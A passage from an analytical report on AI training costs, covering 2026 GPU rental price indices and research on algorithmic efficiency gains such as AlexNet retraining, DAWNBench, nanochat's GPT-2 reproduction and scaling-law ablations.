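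The B200's rental price then peaked at $6.11 on 30 May, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By 7 September it had risen to $6.75, although traders on the prediction market Kalshi had doubted that it would pass its May peak. Ornn's H100 rental price also rose, from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to a Korean news report by 정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

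By November the increase had reached longer contracts as well as short rentals. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that B200 rents for immediate use were 28% higher than in May. Prices rose 22% for twelve-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, while H100 and A100 rents rose more slowly. The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that customers expected the shortage to ease.

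### Why the indices disagree

The two H100 rents for mid-October 2026 used in the first section, $2.74 and $3.53 an hour, measure different things. According to EconoTimes, the lower figure is based on completed rentals at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, with large rentals counting for more. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. A provider with a handful of chips can affect that median as much as one with thousands, and customers may negotiate a lower price than the advertised one.

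Advertised rates also vary widely between providers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, produced for the research firm AIMultiple, listed H200s in early November at prices from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft. Some of that spread reflects different products, because the listings bundle different amounts of memory, networking and support.

Prices also depend on the type of rental. On-demand customers can stop at any time, while reserved customers commit for a period. Interruptible capacity, which many providers call "spot", is cheapest because the provider can take it back. In Sarı's data, the median H100 price is $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved, and interruptible rentals of chips from that period cost 46% less than on-demand rentals from the same provider. A training run can use interruptible chips if it saves its progress often, but restarts waste time and money. Some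 indices use "spot" for any rental that starts immediately, whether or not the provider can interrupt it.

Advertised prices can stay flat during a shortage. Providers usually fix their on-demand prices for long periods and let the share of chips in use vary. SemiAnalysis finds that they often change these prices only after contract prices have moved. Its composite index, which gives the largest cloud companies more weight, stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, even as one-year contract prices jumped. By February, on-demand H100s had sold out, so developers couldn't rent them at the advertised price.

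Better benchmarks are only now appearing. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that S&P Global, whose Platts division publishes reference prices for oil and gas, launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips on 1 December 2026, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible rentals. For a follower planning a long training run, however, a contract price is usually the better guide, because privately negotiated contracts make up most of the market by value.

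### Whether a newer chip saves a renter money

A B200 costs more per hour to rent than an H100, but it is also faster. At 16 bits, Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 2.28 times the H100's speed. A renter saves money per operation only if the B200's rent is less than 2.28 times the H100's. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

The table divides each rent by the number of operations the chip could complete in an hour at peak speed. The rents are the Ornn prices for 7 September and Sarı's median advertised prices for early November.

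| Chip | Rent, September | Cost per 10¹⁸ operations | Rent, November | Cost per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $0.92 | $3.92 | $1.10 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $1.28 | $4.61 | $1.29 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $0.83 | $7.99 | $0.99 |

On both dates, renting B200s instead of H100s saved about 10%. At 30% utilisation and September's rents, the run of 10²⁴ operations would have cost $3.1 million on H100s and $2.8 million on B200s. A small difference in utilisation could cancel that saving. Engineers who reach 35% of peak speed on the H100 would need about 32% on the B200 to break even. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that H100s could still offer the best value for training.

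The comparison can also change within weeks. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November. At that price, the B200 is the cheaper choice only if an H100 costs more than $4.18.

Buyers gain much more from a new generation of chips. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200 delivers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100, so the same peak performance costs 43% less. The GB200 is slightly faster than the related B200, so the two comparisons don't match exactly, but the difference between 43% and 10% is large. This is probably because owners charge for a chip according to the work it can do rather than what it cost them. In a shortage, most of the benefit of a more efficient chip then goes to its owner.

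A follower who can commit to a reserved contract may benefit from new hardware when one who rents by the hour does not. The B300, which has about the same 16-bit speed as the B200, costs $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved in Sarı's November data. Per operation, it is about 5% more expensive than the H100 on demand but 32% cheaper when both are reserved. The reserved prices come from different providers and cover different contract lengths, so the exact saving is uncertain.

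The H200's price shows that renters pay for more than processing speed. In September they paid 39% more for an H200 than for an H100, although its peak speed is no higher. The H200's extra memory helps to run large models for many users at once, and developers who want chips for training have to compete with companies that want them to serve users.

### Why rents rose

Demand for running models grew very quickly in early 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this to image and video generation, open-weight models, and above all AI agents, which work through many steps and often run in parallel. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion one quarter later. SemiAnalysis argues that many customers would accept much higher prices because they get back several times what they spend on AI tools.

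The price of using a model fell during the same year. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage rose as prices fell, but growth in customers' spending slowed sharply. Lower prices for AI services are poor evidence that training has become cheaper, because a company can charge less for a model while paying more for the chips that run it.

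Scarce memory chips held back supply. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common kinds of memory to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, which led some operators to postpone or abandon new clusters. In an interview reported by 张 in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicted that the memory shortage would last several years and that prices would double or triple again.

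By spring, customers had also reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI companies renewed contracts on their old H100s, in some cases until 2028, so those chips did not return to the market. Rental companies hurried to buy more hardware before prices rose further, which made the shortage worse. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero." Companies that could not get Blackwell chips turned to older ones, which helps explain why H100 rents rose four years after the chip's release.

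Much of this account comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells market data and helps AI companies find chips to rent. It sees many deals firsthand, but it has not estimated how much each cause contributed. The independent price records are better evidence of when prices rose than of why they rose.

By late November there were signs, including the unsold servers mentioned earlier, that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said AI start-ups had ordered too much capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The new rent was still well above Ornn's September price, and the EconoTimes figures for the last week of November show that the B200 became more expensive and the B300 cheaper. It is too early to tell whether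 rents have started a lasting fall.

### How rents can rise while chips improve

A chip's purchase price is only part of what a renter pays for. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used continuously for five years costs about $0.59 an hour. The rent also has to cover the rest of the server, the network, the building, electricity, staff, interest and idle time, and the owner keeps what remains as profit. When customers compete for a fixed number of chips, the owner can raise the rent even though the chip cost the same.

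Better chips reduce the cost of adding capacity, but companies need time to make the chips and build data centres. Until that capacity opens, rents depend mainly on how much customers are willing to pay. High rents encourage more construction, which should eventually bring rents down, as happened after the shortage of 2023 and 2024. Rents can therefore rise for a year or two even if the performance per dollar of new chips improves over many years.

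For a follower, the rise in one-year contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 cancelled about ten months of hardware progress at the 49% rate. Better training methods can more than offset that. If rents rise 38% over a year while the operations needed for a given result fall to a third, the result still costs 54% less at the end of the year. If hardware costs then returned to their trend, a follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader would wait about two years to match a result, instead of the year and a half calculated earlier.

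## What retraining experiments show about the cost of an old result

Chip prices and rents show what an operation costs, but not how many operations a result takes. Researchers can measure that by training newer networks to match a level of performance reached years ago, then comparing how many operations the old and new training runs used. These experiments have found very large savings, though always for results that others had already achieved.

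### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as their reference point. They trained a copy of it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. The copy reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label was among its five best guesses for that share of the test images. They then trained newer networks from scratch and noted when each one reached that accuracy.

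Most of the networks came ready-made. Hernandez and Brown used the example models distributed with PyTorch, a popular programming toolkit, added public versions of a few others, and mostly kept the recommended settings. For each network they multiplied three numbers:

operations = operations per image × number of images × passes through them needed to reach the target

AlexNet took 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, took 0.39 billion operations per image and 4 passes. The number of images is the same for both, so EfficientNet-b0 used (0.77 × 90) ÷ (0.39 × 4), or 44, times less computation. The formula omits the backward pass, but including it would triple both totals and leave the ratio unchanged.

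Including the backward pass, training takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet and 6 × 10¹⁵ for EfficientNet. (The paper's appendix gives these totals in teraflop/s-days, but they match its formula only if the unit is 10¹⁵ operations.) At the rental price and utilisation used in the first section, AlexNet's operations would cost about 70 cents today.

The number of operations needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months, faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

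The trend follows the network that needed the fewest operations at each date, and many newer networks needed far more. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more operations than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final accuracy was much higher. ResNet-50, a very influential design from 2015, needed a little under half as many as AlexNet. An imitator who copied the most accurate network of the day would have missed most of the reduction in computation.

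### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

A network can reach the target with less computation by training for fewer passes over the data or by doing less arithmetic in each pass. The table shows how much of the gain came from each for every network that held the efficiency record.

| Network | Published | Passes needed | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from cheaper passes | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
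| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Designers reduced training compute in different ways. Each pass through GoogLeNet took 2.6 times as much compute as a pass through AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed so few passes that it still used less compute overall. ShuffleNet used much less compute per pass but needed more passes. EfficientNet improved mainly by needing fewer passes, and it also halved the compute per pass.

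Hernandez and Brown credit the savings to several published techniques. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network as it trains, cut the operations needed to reach a different accuracy target 14-fold in its inventors' own tests. Other savings came from sparser connections, residual connections that let a signal skip layers, and automated searches for good designs. Hernandez and Brown don't measure each technique's share carefully, and the gains may not simply multiply.

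One saving came only from matching the network's size to the target. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, which its designers had built for higher accuracy, and the smaller network reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times fewer operations. A follower who knows exactly how good a model has to be can save this way, unlike a leader trying to get as far as possible.

### Translation, Go and Dota

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown worked out the savings from published training totals instead of retraining anything. The largest was in translation from English to French. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for its full run and matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through. The saving is therefore

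4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61-fold

in three years, or a halving every six months. Against GNMT, a stronger translation system from one year earlier, the same method gives a ninefold saving. Both figures depend on estimated totals and on the Transformer team's account of when their model passed the older ones.

Roughly a year after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor's performance at the board game Go with about an eighth of the operations. OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five, the system that had beaten the world champions in the video game Dota 2, with a fifth of the original operations. The paper dates this rerun to two months after the championship match, while OpenAI gives three months.

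The Dota figure overstates what better methods contributed. During the ten months of original training, the game's rules changed about every two weeks, so the system had to keep adapting, while the rerun trained only on the final version. The Go and Dota rates also each came from one research group over a short period, so Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing them with the rates for images and translation.

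In both games, the laboratory that first got the result also made it cheaper. DeepMind and OpenAI knew which parts of their first attempts were unnecessary, and an outsider working from a published description would have known less.

### Multiplying the two declines

Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years. If each operation also got 11 times cheaper over that period, as Moore's law implies, the dollar cost fell roughly 480-fold (44 × 11). A training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would then cost about $2 in 2019. This is a 2.4-fold decline per year, and better methods account for about 60% of it on a logarithmic scale.

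The factor of 11 is the less reliable of the two, because it assumes that prices kept pace with Moore's law. If computing per dollar doubled only every 2.5 years, as estimated in 2022 (see the previous section), the hardware factor is 7 and the combined factor is about 300.

Hernandez and Brown do a similar multiplication for the largest training runs. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the number of operations in these runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's record, ShuffleNet v2, was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. They multiply the two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

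The researchers call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. It applies a gain measured on image classification to the largest training runs of 2018, which included systems for playing games and processing language. They suspect that a 25-fold gain is too low for those systems, since translation improved faster, but they can't say how typical image classification was.

Most of the 7.5-million-fold gain came from leaders spending more. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8 over six years. Dividing by that and by the factor of 25 leaves about 37,500, which came from bigger budgets and from using many more chips at once. A follower whose budget stayed the same would have gained only the 8 × 25, or 200-fold. That is a large gain for anyone who wants to reproduce an old result, but very small compared with what the leaders gained.

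### How firm the 44-fold figure is

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold saving in compute instead of 44-fold. The halving time would be less than two months longer, so the trend would still hold, but the size of the saving depends partly on when AlexNet's creators chose to stop training in 2012.

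The newer networks' results are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The usual recipe cuts it tenfold after every 30 passes through the training data. With this kind of stepped schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on pass 31, immediately after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown switched every network except AlexNet to a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. This change, which most engineers would consider minor, shifted some of the measurements by more than a year's worth of progress.

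The four-pass figure for EfficientNet comes from the network's designers, who at Hernandez and Brown's request shortened the warm-up, the gradual start to training, from five passes to one. With the standard warm-up, the network would still have been warming up after four passes, when it is recorded as finished.

Other choices lower the figure. The newer networks' designers aimed for the best final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1% quickly, and Hernandez and Brown did little tuning of their own. Their copy of AlexNet probably also began from better starting values than the original. Because they counted operations, their figure omits the money saved by using lower-precision arithmetic and keeping chips busier. They think the result is an underestimate overall, which seems right for the cost in dollars. For operations alone, 44 could easily be off by a factor of two either way.

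Leaving out development costs can overstate the gains from newer methods, as with the search behind EfficientNet, but it can also understate them. Batch normalisation, for example, reduces development costs because networks that use it train successfully under a wider range of settings. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it didn't learn at all.

### Whether the choice of target matters

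A harder target might have given a different rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because an old network can reach it with a bit more computing. An old network might never reach a very hard target, which would make the computing saved by better methods almost unlimited.

Their alternative was to fit a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred image classifiers. They left out re-implementations and networks that came from automated design searches, which excludes EfficientNet. In the model, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computing, at a rate α_compute, and with each passing year, at a rate α_year. A year of better methods is then worth a certain amount of extra computing, and the time for methods to contribute a doubling is

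doubling time = ln 2 × α_compute ÷ α_year

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this at nine months, much faster than 16 months. But their 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 25 months, so the two estimates are consistent, as Epoch AI points out in its summary of the work.

The fitted model also shows that the operations needed fall faster for higher accuracy targets. For 60% top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess, they halve every 7.7 months. The halving time is 7.5 months at 70%, 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84%, and 0.7, or about three weeks, at 88%.

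Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the choice of accuracy target can change the estimated rate tenfold, but almost all of that range comes from the 88% target, which was slightly above what the best networks of the time achieved without extra training data. Between 60% and 80%, the rate hardly changes. Hernandez and Brown also found little change when they repeated their analysis for ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, which gave a tenfold saving in computing over four years and a halving time of 17 months.

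The low target explains little of the gap between 9 and 16 months, because the fitted model still gives less than 8 months near AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%. Erdil and Besiroglu offer a second explanation, that old networks run better on modern software, which makes later progress look smaller. AlexNet's improved starting values are an example, but faster software libraries don't count because they shorten a run without changing the number of operations. Much of the gap may be noise in a small set of published results.

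The target matters most near the frontier, where a follower trying to catch a leader would be working. Old methods may be unable to reach the result there at any realistic cost, and cheap chips can't make up for not knowing the new method.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how much of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks came from better methods. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, methods account for 65% of the gain in accuracy and more computing for the rest. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, two later networks, methods account for only 25%, more computing for 50% and extra data for the rest. Followers without money could therefore share in the early progress more easily than in the later.

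### A contest priced in dollars

DAWNBench, the Stanford contest mentioned in the first section, measured cost directly. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* defines the objective as the total price of the public cloud machines needed to train a classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The record in Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* includes these entries:

| Date | Entrant | Cost | Training time | Hardware |
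|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford | $2,323 | 13 days 11 hours | 4 Nvidia M60s |
| October 2017 | Stanford | $1,113 | 10 days 4 hours | 8 Nvidia K80s |
| January 2018 | DIUX | $358 | 14.6 hours | 8 Nvidia V100s |
| April 2018 | Google | $49 | 7.5 hours | Google TPU |
| September 2018 | Google | $12.60 | 2.7 hours | Google TPU |
| March 2020 | Alibaba | $7.43 | 22 minutes | One cloud server |

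Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, which must be a mistake, because the first entries came a month later. The official record dates it to September 2018, so the 184-fold fall in cost took eleven months.

The starting point makes the fall in cost look bigger than it was. Stanford's organisers entered two baselines in the same month, and the saving is 88-fold when measured from the cheaper one. Both baselines used ResNet-152, a larger network than the task required, and most later entrants switched to ResNet-50. In the eighteen months after September 2018, the cost fell only another 1.7-fold. Much of the first year's gain came from fixing an expensive first attempt, so that rate is not a sound basis for projecting later savings.

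The $2,323 run cost $7.20 per hour of training and the $12.60 run cost $4.60, so the hourly price fell only 1.6-fold while training time fell 118-fold. The TPU did far more work per hour than the older M60s, so hardware contributed more than the 1.4-fold gain expected from a year of Moore's law. Entrants got several years of hardware progress at once by switching to a chip designed for neural networks.

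It is hard to say how much of the rest came from methods, because the improvements depended on one another. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) analyses the best entry on CIFAR10, a smaller image test, to see which optimisations mattered. High performance required chips with 16-bit arithmetic, software that could use it, and a training recipe suited to large batches of images. A follower who had the chips but not the recipe would have missed much of the gain.

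Listed prices don't always match what people paid. The official record gives $72.40 for the April 2018 entry from fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning. According to the group's own account, *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), it paid about a third of that.

Followers can pay less to reproduce an old result if they accept a slower training run. In March 2020, Alibaba's team trained the same network on sixteen servers in under three minutes for $14.42, twice the price of using one server for 22 minutes.

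### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, is closer to current AI and allows a comparison over a longer period. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open project for training chatbots. Willison (2026) quotes his claim that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell roughly 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 in January 2026.

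The arithmetic is simple. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, at $8 an hour each, and Karpathy used eight H100s for about three hours, at $3 an hour each:

2019: 32 devices × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

2026: 8 devices × 3.04 hours × $3 = $73

The first run took 5,376 device-hours and the second took 24.3, a 221-fold reduction. Each device-hour was also 2.7 times cheaper in the second run, so the total cost fell 589-fold, or 2.5-fold a year over seven years. As in DAWNBench, the lower hourly price accounts for very little of the saving.

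nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the 221-fold reduction to better hardware, faster software, a new rule for updating the parameters, changes to the network, and better training text. Price trends allow a rough split between hardware and everything else. At 49% a year, the rate from the previous section, computing per dollar would rise 16-fold in seven years, leaving a factor of 36 for everything else. At the older rate of 32% a year, hardware would account for a factor of 7 and everything else for a factor of 84.

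Methods, data and software therefore cut the cost by 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown's figure for AlexNet is similar, at 1.7-fold, despite covering a different task in a different decade. Both rates are well below the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier for language models. If frontier results got cheaper only as fast as GPT-2 did, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait about 2.5 years rather than 1.5.

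Research on optimisation software has separated the effects of hardware and methods more cleanly. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Koch and colleagues ran old and new versions of the software on both old and new computers. The computers had become about 20 times faster, and the software about 9 times faster on one class of problems and 50 times faster on another. The equivalent for GPT-2 would be to run OpenAI's 2019 code on H100s and Karpathy's code on the old TPUs.

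Engineering skill accounts for part of the low price. Documentation for nanochat hosted on Mintlify lists the January run's total as 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight H100s finished them in 10,949 seconds, so each chip ran at 50% of its peak speed, compared with the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for large runs. At 30%, the same run would cost about $120.

### Falling records and rising rents

The cost of matching GPT-2 on the same eight chips kept falling after January. Willison reported in *nanochat* that a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2 took about 12 hours to train in October 2025, or $288 at $24 an hour for the whole machine. Karpathy needed 3.04 hours by 29 January and 2.76 a week later, after moving to 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches. A change of training text cut the time to 2.02 hours on 4 March, according to nanochat's records. Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT* lists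 two further records, of 1.80 and 1.65 hours, and attributes the changes behind both to an AI agent. RepoPilot dates the 1.65-hour record to 14 March.

Rental prices were rising over the same months. The table shows what the January and March runs would cost at the rental price Karpathy assumed and at three prices EconoTimes reported in late 2026.

| H100 rent per hour | January run (24.3 GPU-hours) | March run (13.2 GPU-hours) |
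|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (completed rentals, mid-October) | $67 | $36 |
| $2.95 (implied price, 28 November) | $72 | $39 |
| $3.00 (Karpathy's assumption) | $73 | $40 |
| $3.53 (median advertised rent, mid-October) | $86 | $47 |

Even at the highest of these rental prices, the March run costs a third less than the January run did at $3, because six weeks of better methods saved more than the price increase added. The chip shortage hardly matters for a run this small, since anyone who can find one available machine for an afternoon can do it.

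Some of these records would not show up in a count of operations. With 8-bit numbers, each training step is slightly less accurate but much faster, so the run costs less even if the amount of arithmetic stays about the same. According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a developer can shorten training without reducing operations by using lower precision or keeping the chips busier. Contests on fixed hardware capture savings from both fewer operations and faster execution, and exclude changes in chip prices. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants race to train a language model to a set loss on eight H100s (METR, 2026). Many of nanochat's improvements began there. As of April 2026, AI agents had set four of the speedrun's recent records.

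New training text made retraining cheaper, but the $73 doesn't include the cost of collecting and filtering that text. It also excludes the dozens of trial runs Karpathy's team used to work out how the best settings change with model size.

### Why an old target is easier

Everyone who competed to match AlexNet or GPT-2 knew that the target was reachable and how to test for it. In nanochat, a model counts as matching GPT-2 if it beats GPT-2's average of 0.2565 on CORE, a set of 22 tests. The documentation explains how to train a slightly oversized model and stop just as it passes that score, and two of the first three record runs finished within 0.002 of it. A model that just passes could still be worse than GPT-2 at something outside the 22 tests. OpenAI had no such target in 2019 and had to decide how large a model to train without knowing what it could do.

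Measuring against a fixed target also leaves out the progress that made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown start their count with AlexNet, so they exclude the gain from AlexNet itself, although no earlier system had performed as well. They suggest that matching the Go program AlphaGo by enlarging DQN, an older game-playing method, could easily have taken a thousand times as much computing or more. They expect the largest reductions in computing to come before anyone achieves a result, when nobody can measure them. For a follower who lacks the key idea, that thousandfold increase may be more relevant than the 44-fold reduction.

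The examples are also not a random sample, because Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed that progress had been large. They leave open whether the same techniques would help as much on other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

Money was never the main obstacle to copying GPT-2, since many university departments could have found $43,000 in 2019. Once the cost fell to $73, students could afford it too. The 2024 OpenAI frontier training run described in the first section took at least 86 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $236 million at the October 2026 rental price. If that cost fell 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, a developer with $10 million could afford the run after about three and a half years.

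Even that estimate assumes that followers learn the improved methods as they appear. GPT-2's imitators could learn them because OpenAI had described the model and contributors to nanochat and the speedrun publish their code. A follower trying to match an unpublished method would have to discover the improvements independently, and the AlexNet and GPT-2 cases don't show how long that takes.

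## Experiments on whether new methods help small training runs

The developers who matched AlexNet and GPT-2 for a few dollars used methods that work on small networks. A leading laboratory's newest method may help large training runs but do little for small ones. Researchers have tested this by training networks of several sizes with and without a given method.

### Removing one component at a time

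In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system, or replace it with an older version, and measure how much worse the system performs. For language models, they usually measure loss. They can express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study they have since revised, treat this gain as a function of training compute. If the old method reaches a certain loss with C operations, the new method reaches it with

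C ÷ f(C)

operations. For a scale-independent method, f(C) is the same number everywhere, so a student with one chip saves the same proportion as OpenAI. For a scale-dependent method, f(C) grows with C, and the student saves less.

The ablations used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues compared how much computing each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest all versions could reach.

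| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalisation | Rescales values inside the network | From after each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Decides how to change the parameters | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms values within a layer | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
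| Type of normalisation | Rescales values inside the network | From LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of each training step | Between three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual ones. Including the switch from the pre-transformer design, that product is 21.7-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete old and new systems. For four changes made within the transformer, the product is 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

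They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine, so the swap exaggerates how much better modern engines are. A follower who adds up the savings reported in separate papers will overestimate the total for the same reason. The combined figures are rough. Using individual training curves instead of lines fitted through many runs gives 5.9-fold and 2.7-fold, still below the predictions.

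### The transformer's advantage at successive scales

Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once during training.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted to each a curve of the same form as the Chinchilla formula given earlier:

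L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Only A and α differ between the designs. The exponent α is 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as computing grows. To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs computing proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in computing.

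The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations and 29 times as efficient near the top of the tested range. If the fitted curves are extended to the largest training runs of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, it is about 77 times as efficient. On the same curves, a follower with a hundredth of a leader's computing would have got a sixth of the leader's gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer.

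The LSTM in these experiments was a generic design from 2012, and few researchers have studied how best to scale one up. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested a modernised version at 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it reached a lower loss than transformers with the same amount of computing. The 77-fold figure therefore measures progress over one old design, and switching to transformers was not the only way to make that progress.

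### Dividing computing between model size and data

The other strongly scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so on a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional computing into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the computing would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), based on more than 400 training runs at DeepMind, concluded that the same developer should increase parameters and text equally, by about 3.2 times each. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its predecessor Gopher, and trained on four times as much text with the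 same computing. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

Any follower could adopt the published rule for free. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much it saves by putting Kaplan's recommendations into the Chinchilla formula for loss. The table shows values calculated from their result at several scales, with costs at the October 2026 rental price used earlier.

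| Operations | Rental cost | Factor by which the Chinchilla rule cuts computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | $2.60 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | $260 | 1.2 |
| 10²² | $26,000 | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | $2.6 million | 18 |
| 10²⁵ | $26 million | 46 |

A student spending $260 would hardly notice the difference, while a company spending $26 million under the old rule would waste about 98% of its money. The bottom rows assume that developers would have kept following the 2020 advice at scales far beyond the experiments behind it, which is doubtful. The saving is close to nothing at 10¹⁹ operations but larger below 10¹⁷, so it doesn't rise steadily with the size of the run.

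Small experiments had produced Kaplan's mistaken 2020 scaling rule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to Kaplan's small models and to a parameter count that omitted the embeddings, which represent individual tokens and make up a large share of a small model's parameters. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected the computing cost of the last layer, the length of the warm-up, and optimiser settings that should have changed with scale. After these corrections, their experiments agreed with Chinchilla. A follower who works from small trials can make similar mistakes, which become expensive only when the run grows.

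### Why two changes make up 88% of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues used their curves to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023. A large run in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Kaplan's transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The product of the unrounded factors is 3,360.

Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By this measure, the 352-fold gain makes up 72% of the total 3,360-fold gain and the 3.7-fold gain another 16%, so the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. That share applies to the gain at 2023 scale, and the same two changes contribute far less in a small run.

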